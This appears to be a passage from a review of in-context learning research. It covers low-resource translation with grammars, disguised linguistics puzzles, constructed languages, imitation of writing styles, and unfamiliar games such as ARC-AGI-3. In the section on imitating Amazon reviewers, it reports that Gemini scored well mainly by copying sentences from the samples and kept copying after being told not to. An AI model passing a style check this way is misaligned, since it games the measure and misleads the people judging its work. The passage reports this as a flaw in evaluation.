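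A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri also translated 102 of the dictionary sentences, using the dictionary and the grammar. To judge naturalness, native speakers chose between each translation and one by another native speaker. To judge meaning, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A score of 100 would mean that the judges chose the model's or the linguist's translation half the time, showing no preference for the native speaker's.

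| Dictionary sentences | chrF | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with the example sentences | 19.2 | 15 | 29 |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 12 | 27 |

On the humanitarian sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 23.4 with the grammar and 24.3 with the examples, so the grammar did not help with unfamiliar subjects either. The explanations had no visible benefit, but the differences in the human judgements are small enough to be due to chance, so we can't conclude that the explanations did harm.

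The linguist was trained to use grammars and worked carefully through the relevant chapters, but did no better than GPT-4.1 did with the examples, which makes it harder to blame the model. This was only one person, but a grammar may leave out much of what a translator needs, such as which of several possible words people would use.

The Kanuri scores are also far below those for Kalamang. One likely reason is that the Kanuri sentences are longer and cover subjects such as the protective gear needed to use a grass cutter. On simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, GPT-4.1 reached 32.6. Near-human performance in Kalamang therefore probably depended in part on how easy the test was.

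Other languages mostly fit the same pattern. In 2024, Hus and Anastasopoulos extended the experiment to 16 languages, using GPT-4 Turbo. According to Shaw and colleagues, in all but three cases the model did better with only a dictionary and example sentences than when it also had the full grammar book. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this research, calls the best translations into English "almost usable".

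### When stated rules do help

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) found a setting where explanations were more useful than examples. They disguised French and Latin with ciphers that replace each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so the grammar stays regular but the model can't recognise the words. Each test phrase had its own cipher, so each was effectively in a new language.

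They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in December 2024. The prompt always included dictionary entries for the words in the phrase, and only exact translations counted as correct. Without step-by-step working, the model translated 2% of phrases into English correctly with the dictionary entries alone. Adding the translated examples from the relevant grammar passages raised this to 14%, and adding the full passages, with their explanations, raised it to 31%.

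Translating into the disguised language was much harder, and the model got only 6% correct even with the full passages. It could rarely follow several rules at once. It formed 41% of simple plurals correctly, but almost none of the phrases in which a verb, a noun and an adjective all had to change.

GPT-4o-mini had far more help in this setup than Gemini had with the Kalamang book. The researchers had already found the relevant passages for it, and no phrase was longer than a sentence. Gemini had to find the relevant rules among about 80,000 words of explanation. So a model may be able to apply a rule and still get little from a whole grammar.

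Fine-tuning on worked solutions greatly improved the model's use of grammar passages, but only for the kinds of grammar in the training set. When the model worked step by step, its accuracy in translating into the disguised languages based on French rose from 13% to 88%. For those based on Latin, which the researchers had left out of training, accuracy stayed below 1%.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (June 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to reward small models for translations with a high chrF score. The prompts contained dictionary entries, similar example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. Kalamang was not among the training languages. With these materials in the prompt, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, improved from 25.6 to 34.6 chrF when translating into Kalamang.

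On four other languages outside the training set, the model's average score rose from 17 to 25 with reinforcement learning but fell to 4 with ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to use the materials, a skill that carried over to new languages better than what fine-tuning taught it.

To see which materials mattered, they trained and tested the model again with one component missing:

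| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None of these | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Examples therefore still helped these small models more than explanations did. But the software chose only two grammar passages for each sentence, by looking for overlapping text. A passage on marking objects might share no words with a sentence about a dog and a fish, so the model may often have received the wrong rules.

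### Working out rules from a few examples

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, give contestants a few words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the rules that a grammar book would supply. Contestants can solve every puzzle from the information it contains, without knowing the language. But a model may have learned the language in training, and then a correct answer wouldn't show that it inferred the rules from the puzzle.

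Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LingOly-TOO*, deal with this by changing the spelling. The method is easy to see in a small puzzle about Turkish plurals, with an invented disguise:

| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| house, houses | ev, evler | az, aztak |
| eye, eyes | göz, gözler | vol, voltak |
| horse, horses | at, atlar | eg, egtek |
| arm, arms | kol, kollar | röt, röttek |
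| lake, lakes | göl, ? | vot, ? |

In Turkish, the plural ending is *-ler* after *e* or *ö* and *-lar* after *a* or *o*, so the answer is *göller*. A model that knows Turkish can give this answer without looking at the other rows. The disguised version requires the same reasoning, but remembering Turkish no longer helps. Its ending is *-tak* after *a* or *o* and *-tek* after *e* or *ö*, which gives *vottak*.

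The disguise has to keep certain groups of letters together. Speakers pronounce *e* and *ö* with the tongue further forward than *a* and *o*, which is why words with vowels from the two groups take different endings. Swapping one whole group for the other preserves this pattern, but shuffling the vowels at random could hide it. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each of 82 problems from the UK olympiad and produced up to six disguised versions of each problem. They also removed the names of the languages.

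The best models' scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to at most 48% on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. On the disguised problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with extended reasoning and 30% without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% with high reasoning effort and 13% with low. The score of Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model without such reasoning, fell from 8.7% to 5.0%.

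Unfamiliar spelling could make a puzzle harder even for someone who knows nothing about the language. To check this, the researchers gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, who scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same problems, so that drop isn't evidence that they had relied on knowledge of the languages. But across all models, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 on the Italian one, which is more than unfamiliar spelling can plausibly explain.

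Scoring was strict because a wrong answer can look much like the right one. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, *kahma* means "iguana" and *kahmanama* means "your iguana", where "your" refers to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which uses the wrong possessive form. This answer would score about 72 on chrF, but Khouja and colleagues gave it zero.

Newer models do much better at these puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were previously unpublished. Members of the official jury graded selected answers and explanations much as they grade the contestants'. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have earned a gold medal and fourth place. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The researchers also combined four mid-size open models by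 picking the best answer to each question, but the combination scored only 20.3, lower than more than half of the contestants.

The five languages have little text online, and prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the results. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 75% of words from these languages and Opus 4.8 only 53%, yet Opus was much better at the puzzles. Removing the languages' names and background information lowered Opus's score by 3 points, well within the margin of error. But the researchers didn't disguise the spelling, so models could still have used any words they knew.

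The jury found that the models often reasoned question by question, whereas people tended to build a single analysis of the whole problem. Gemini, for example, gave contradictory accounts of how one language forms its colour words, partly because the researchers had asked for a separate explanation with each question. In Komnzo, a language of New Guinea, no model identified the verb part *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the more distant past.

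Even so, a model that can win a gold medal has to find rules and apply them to new cases. The reliance on examples in the Kalamang experiments may therefore be partly a weakness of older and smaller models. Opus 4.8 might get more out of the grammar than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, although finding the relevant rules in a long book is a different problem from discovering them in a short puzzle.

### Constructed languages

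Languages invented for people to speak, such as Esperanto and Klingon, help to separate vocabulary from the rest of a language, because some borrow their words and others make them up. "All human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human* in Interlingua, which a reader of French or Spanish can roughly follow. In Kotava, which has a made-up vocabulary, it begins *Kot ayik sokoblir*.

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 constructed languages in August 2026, without giving them a grammar. When translating into English, the ten open models averaged 35.2 chrF++ from languages with borrowed words, such as Interlingua, and 14.5 from languages with invented ones. A list of relevant words raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. The models' higher scores on languages with borrowed words therefore came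 largely from words they already knew.

Training removed much of this advantage. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on translated sentences, with a separate version for each language:

| Translating from English into | Before | After about a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Quenya, an Elvish language by J. R. R. Tolkien | 8.6 | 68.3 |
| Klingon, from *Star Trek* | 7.9 | 56.5 |

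The test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so these scores may overstate how well the model would translate other kinds of text.

The model's progress in Toki Pona shows that it learned more than single words. The language has only about 130 words, so speakers combine them to describe anything else. Before training, the model left "eels" in English when it translated "My hovercraft is full of eels". After about 260,000 tokens of training, it translated "hovercraft" as "water-moving house" and "eels" as "rope fish". It learned this way of describing things from translated sentences alone.

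## Can a model write in the style of any author?

An author's style is a set of habits that a reader can pick up from examples, as with Toki Pona's way of naming things. These habits include sentence length, punctuation and favourite phrases, and few writers could state the rules they follow.

A model needs no samples to write a story in the style of Ernest Hemingway, because its training data almost certainly contains his prose, along with criticism and parodies of it. A good imitation therefore shows only that the model has stored a well-known style. Testing whether it can learn a new style requires an unknown writer, such as a colleague of the user. If the user pastes in a few of the colleague's emails and asks for another, the model has to work out the style from those samples.

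### Sixteen Reddit posts

*Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch, 2022) introduced the problem of imitating people who are not famous. Earlier methods often needed more than 100,000 words by the target author. Patel and colleagues used 16 posts, about 500 tokens, from each Reddit user and asked models to rewrite one user's posts in another's style without changing the meaning.

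In one method of imitating a user's style, a model first paraphrases that user's posts in a neutral style. The prompt then pairs each neutral version with its original and ends with a neutral version of the post to rewrite. For a user who posted in capitals without full stops, one model turned "That short throw was nice." into "IT WAS A GOOD SHORT THROW".

To score the results, the researchers used software that turns a set of posts into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It learned to give similar lists to posts by the same person. The "towards" score measures how far the rewriting moved the posts towards the target user:

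$$\text{towards} = \frac{S(\text{rewritten}, \text{target}) - S(\text{original}, \text{target})}{1 - S(\text{original}, \text{target})}$$

S is the similarity of two embeddings, from 0 to 1, and a negative result counts as zero. If the original posts have a similarity of 0.60 to the target user's and the rewritten ones reach 0.65, the score is 0.05 / 0.40, or about 0.13. The best model, BLOOM, scored between 0.11 and 0.16 on three sets of users. Hand-written rules for features such as capitals, contractions and punctuation scored 0.03 to 0.06. BLOOM was much better at removing the original style, covering 70% to 86% of the ideal distance away from it.

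### How measures of style can mislead

*Authorship attribution* uses software trained on samples from a fixed list of authors to pick the most likely author of a text. Authors differ in subject matter as well as style, so the software may identify a reporter who covers the oil industry by the word "barrel". A model can then get credit for imitating that reporter just by writing about oil.

*Authorship verification* tests whether the same person wrote two texts, often by checking whether their embeddings are similar enough. Shared subject matter can produce a false match, and a model can also pass by copying sentences from the author's writing samples.

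Untrained people find it hard to judge who wrote a text from its style. When Patel and colleagues showed people posts by two Reddit users and asked which user had written another post, 77.6% of the answers were right, compared with 84% for the embedding software. On posts that models had rewritten, the human judges barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

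AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whose style it is in, so a text can pass as human and still sound nothing like the author it was meant to imitate.

Some researchers use another language model as the judge, which can be circular. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had the model Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers. In one method, it first wrote a profile of the blogger's style and then worked from the profile. A judging model, which had made its own list of the blogger's traits, found 54% of those traits in the imitations but only 43% in the blogger's real posts. This is probably because the profile and the list included similar features.

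The prompt can also reveal an author's style to the model. When Sawant prompted the model with the first sentence of a blogger's real post and no other samples, the judge attributed half of the resulting texts to the blogger. With a neutral summary as the prompt instead, the share fell to 22%.

### Everyday authors in four genres

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used several of these measures together. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on imitating 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model wrote over 40,000 texts. It usually received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write a text from the summary in that person's style. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

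These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of texts for which the true author was among the attribution software's top five guesses. The last gives the percentage that the detector GPTZero classified as human:

| Genre | Author's own texts | Imitations with five samples | Imitations with no samples | Passed as human, with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
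| News | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 20.5 |
| Email | 79.8 | 59.6 | 28.9 | 54.3 |
| Reddit | 89.7 | 35.6 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Blogs | 95.5 | 44.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 |

Most of the score that makes news look like the easiest genre has little to do with style. The software identified the right journalist for 88% of the articles that Gemini wrote without seeing any of the journalist's work, so it was probably relying on the subject. Verification had the same problem because it compared each imitation with the text that the summary described. It accepted 94% of the news articles written without samples.

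The result for email is more convincing. Samples raised Gemini's attribution score by 31 points, closing about 60% of the gap between the emails it wrote without samples and the authors' own. They closed a third of the gap for blogs and less than a quarter for Reddit. In the verification test, 96% of Gemini's emails were accepted, compared with 66% of its Reddit posts and 21% of its blog posts. Emails may be easier to imitate because people repeat the same greetings and sign-offs.

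Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference on any measure. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse. The average score for email across three models fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show too little of the author's range.

The detector GPTZero classified at least 99% of the authors' own texts as human, compared with 17% of GPT-4o's emails and less than 1% of its texts in the other genres. More of Gemini's texts passed as human, but the researchers suspect that this is because GPTZero is best at spotting text from OpenAI's models. GPTZero's results also sometimes conflicted with the measures of style. When the samples were about as long as the text to be written, the share of Reddit posts that passed as human rose from 11% to 52%, but the share that matched the right author on features such as word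 choice fell from 72% to 57%.

### Did newer models close the gap?

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers, each with an unusually consistent style. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words, and had to imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its embedding was close enough to those of the samples. The cutoff was the one that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

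| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. The researchers found only 58 when they compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced its total to 690.

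The other models rarely came close. GPT-5.2's imitations were at an average distance of 0.45 from the samples, whereas reviews by the same person are typically 0.20 apart and reviews by different people 0.37 apart. By this measure, GPT-5.2's imitations resembled their targets less, on average, than another person's reviews did. For most of the models, the more consistent reviewers were easier to imitate, but having an unusual style made no significant difference.

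Sawant found the same pattern in blogs. Sets of real posts had an average similarity of 0.76 when they were by the same blogger and 0.63 when they were by different bloggers. Qwen's imitations had a similarity of only 0.51 to the target blogger's posts when it was given five samples, and 0.48 when it was given no information about the blogger. Its imitations of different bloggers were much more similar to each other, at 0.86.

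The imitations did vary with the target. In 92% of comparisons, the software rated two sets of imitations of the same blogger as more alike than sets imitating two different bloggers. Shared subject matter may explain part of this, since all the imitations of a given blogger came from the same five summaries. But at most, the samples shifted Qwen's writing slightly, and it still wrote in its own style.

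### Famous authors, with and without fine-tuning

If models struggled to imitate everyday authors mainly because they don't know their work, prompting should work well for famous ones. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the passage's content.

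The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to produce the excerpts from the descriptions. They left out the passages that the writers and models would later have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the model's passage. The figures for prompting are calculated from the study's odds ratios:

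| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Lay readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The study's odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. The 74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16 because the study divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. The lay readers' 51% is weak evidence that prompted models matched the writers on style, since those readers hardly agreed with each other.

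Experts strongly preferred human imitations to those of prompted models, even though the models had 20 excerpts to work from and their pretraining data probably included many of the 30 authors. This suggests that an author's fame is not enough for a prompted model to imitate them well. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o did better than the human writers on style for 29 of the authors. The most natural interpretation is that the model can represent an author's style, but a prompt does not get it to write in that style.

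Fine-tuning removed many of the features that make text sound like AI, as the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. But GPT-4o must also have captured something specific to each author, because it beat the human imitations on closeness to the author, and those did not sound like AI either.

It is less clear whether GPT-4o learned this from the fine-tuning. If the authors' books were already in its pretraining data, fine-tuning may have made a stored style easier to use. The amount an author had published made almost no difference to the results, which fits that explanation but could also mean that even the shortest collection was long enough to learn from. Judging by the reported costs, GPT-4o processed roughly 0.9 million tokens, counting any repeats, for the author with the least text, compared with about 500 for each of Patel and colleagues'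 Reddit users. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn a style from a few emails.

### Does post-training impose a house style?

Prompting may also fail even when a model is able to learn an author's style. Post-training rewards clear, polished answers, and may push the model so strongly towards one house style that writing samples in the prompt can't overcome it.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same human-written openings, in genres ranging from news to fiction, and the researchers kept only continuations similar in length to the human originals. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written but only 9.2% of the base models'. This gap may overstate the difference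 in style, because detectors probably learn mostly from the output of post-trained models, which are the ones people use.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, avoided that problem by measuring style directly. They used OLMo 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Each version continued stories from *The New Yorker* after reading between 40% and 90% of the text, so it had a long sample of the author's style. The researchers then measured how much style varied from story to story, and how far the continuations as a group were from the human ones:

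| Version of OLMo 32B | Variation between stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After training on example answers | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Post-training reduced the variation to about half the human level. It also made the model less responsive to the kind of story it was continuing. Human continuations of *New Yorker* stories differed greatly in style from those of stories on StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction. The largest gap between human collections was 0.61 on the table's distance scale, compared with 0.01 between the final model's continuations of them.

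Part of the first drop in variation may come from the prompts, because the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction. This difference can't explain the further drop after preference training. Style narrowed less uniformly in other families of models, and Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the training data caused the narrowing in OLMo.

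The base model was not a good imitator either. Its style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, so it did not keep to the style it was given. Other comparisons of base models with human writing have had mixed results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 models, including some base models, and found that all of them differed from human text on at least 15 of 24 features, for example by beginning too many sentences with "However".

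Post-training therefore explains why many models' texts sound alike, and probably part of why prompting fails. But this does not mean that a model without post-training would reproduce an unknown person's style from a few samples.

### Training models to imitate strangers

Fine-tuning also helps with ordinary users, though less. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained a small set of extra weights for each user and applied them to text that an AI had edited. AI judges rated how machine-like the results sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. The average fell from 6.85 to 5.34, compared with 3.47 for human paragraphs. These ratings don't show whether the text sounded more like the user.

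In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on many authors to teach it the general skill of imitation. HyperStyler, which has 867 million weights, takes a sentence to rewrite and samples by a new author, and estimates which samples are most relevant to the sentence. A second network then turns the style of those samples into temporary adjustments to the model, so imitating a new author requires no further training.

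On the Reddit users from the 2022 study, HyperStyler had a "towards" score of 0.152, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.117 with a prompt. Human judges also compared each rewritten sentence with the original and chose the one closer to the target author's style. They chose HyperStyler's version over the original 61% of the time and GPT-5.4's 47% of the time, so GPT-5.4's rewriting brought no visible improvement in matching the author's style.

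BLOOM averaged 0.13 on the same users in 2022. It is a far weaker model than GPT-5.4 but had no post-training, so its score is some support for the house-style explanation. The comparison is loose because the two models had different prompts.

HyperStyler gets only about 15% of the way to a new author's style, and its performance depends on the styles in its training data. When Shin and colleagues trained it on Reddit posts, it scored 0.152 on Reddit users who were not in the training data. The score fell to 0.073 when they trained it on blogs and to 0.036 with news, where authors differ much less from one another.

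## Can a model play a game it has never met?

Games have an advantage over writing styles as a test because nobody has to judge whether a player won. New games are also easy to invent.

The difficulty of an unfamiliar game depends partly on what the player knows at the start. A model given written rules only needs to apply them, while a model without them has to find out by experiment what each button does and what counts as winning.

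### Agents trained on many games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google trained a single network on recorded play from 41 Atari games and tested whether this helped it learn five others, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. After further training on a small amount of play from each of the five, the network did better than networks that learned those games from scratch, so some of its skill carried over.

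DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Zolna and colleagues introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was much broader. It trained on 604 tasks, and the same 1.2 billion weights could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers held back four tasks and fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on demonstrations of each. Pretraining generally helped on three of them, but a network with no pretraining did better on the fourth, the Atari game Boxing. The researchers suggested that Atari screens look too different from the rest of the data for much to transfer.

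Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games, so if broad training helped with new games, it should have had an advantage in Boxing. Both agents learned the new games through fine-tuning, so neither result shows that a model can learn a game while playing it.

### Games with written rules

A language model can read a rulebook, but it doesn't have to play directly from it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at DeepMind had a model turn the rules into a program:

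1. The model receives the rules in English and some recorded play.
2. It writes Python code that lists the legal moves, works out what each one does, and recognises when the game is over and who won.
3. The system checks the code against the recorded play, and the model fixes any errors.
4. A search algorithm uses the code to try out many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best results.

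In card games and others with hidden information, the model also writes code that estimates what the player can't see. The researchers tested ten games, including four they had invented. In nine of them, the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly.

This is similar to how coding agents wrote Python to generate Brainfuck. The model has to understand the rules well enough to program them, but most of the skill at playing comes from the search.

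Models that choose their own moves have done worse in new games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma, Huang and colleagues had a language model invent two-player games, then trained an opponent for each by reinforcement learning. Given the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of the time, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%. Each opponent had practised its game extensively, so losing to it doesn't show that a model failed to understand the rules. The games may also be less original than they seem, since a language model wrote them.

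Changing the rules of a famous game creates a different difficulty, because habits from the original can mislead the player. For example, GPT-4 performed near chance when judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, though this result dates from 2023, before reasoning models.

### Games without instructions

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* come with no rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The original prompt told models that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, but not what winning meant.

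In one game, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the goal is to copy a small picture shown in the top left corner by turning the bucket the right way before each dip.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless beyond a few basics, such as knowing that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. Blind trial and error had worked in the preview games, so ARC Prize checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps could not beat any level after the first.

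There are 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play them |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize tests commercial models on them |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize uses them in its open competition |

The private games are designed to have different mechanics from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help only a little. The semi-private set is called that because commercial models run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the games there.

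### What the score measures

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its statement that humans score 100% therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. The comparison is with the median person among those who completed the level on their first encounter with the game:

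$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human's number of actions, so the lowest score for completing a level is about 4%. A model that uses fewer actions than the human earns a small bonus, which can make up for levels in the same game where it used more.

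Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. Suppose a person needs 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three levels. A model takes 10, 40 and 60, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 15\%$$

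Only actions in the game count towards the score. A model can reason for any length of time before each one, so the score measures how much experience the model needs rather than how much computation.

### Why the first models scored under 1%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 25, 2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The later technical paper gives four models' scores on the semi-private games at release. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If the games had five levels, even a model that matched the median person on the first level of each game and then stopped would score 6.7%.

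The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on May 1. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another used the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture and scored zero.

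The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake with ciphers, when it replaced an encoded sentence with a more ordinary one. In both cases the model fell back on something common in its training data when it could not make sense of its input.

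A model could win a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to clear this way. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes mentioned the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

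The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little less direct. It did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for more explicit descriptions.

### How two settings tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. OpenAI thought this was strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

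OpenAI's models think in private messages before they act. ARC Prize's harness discarded these messages after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. It had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including Sol's early moves and notes.

OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, has the model summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48%.

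This changes how we should read the earlier failures. Losing its earlier reasoning would explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered. It less easily explains Opus 4.7's main fault, which was holding on to a wrong theory. Even with both settings on, Sol still did worse than the average tester, so the harness was only part of the problem.

ARC Prize used such a simple harness because a harness can contain strategies that its human designers worked out, in which case the score partly measures their intelligence instead of the model's. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had seen neither game, so the harness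 did carry over to one new game. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless presents the result as clear evidence that success on games a designer has seen doesn't carry over to others.

The Duke harness lets a model run Python code to search its own history, which is a form of memory rather than a strategy for a particular game. OpenAI's two settings are even more general because they have nothing to do with games. People tested on *ARC-AGI-3* also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems fairer to let models keep their reasoning when comparing them with people. The case for a harness that treats every model alike is stronger when comparing companies.

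### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize adopted both approaches for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The *standard* harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games:

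| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also cost less to run at higher effort levels because it finished games in fewer actions.

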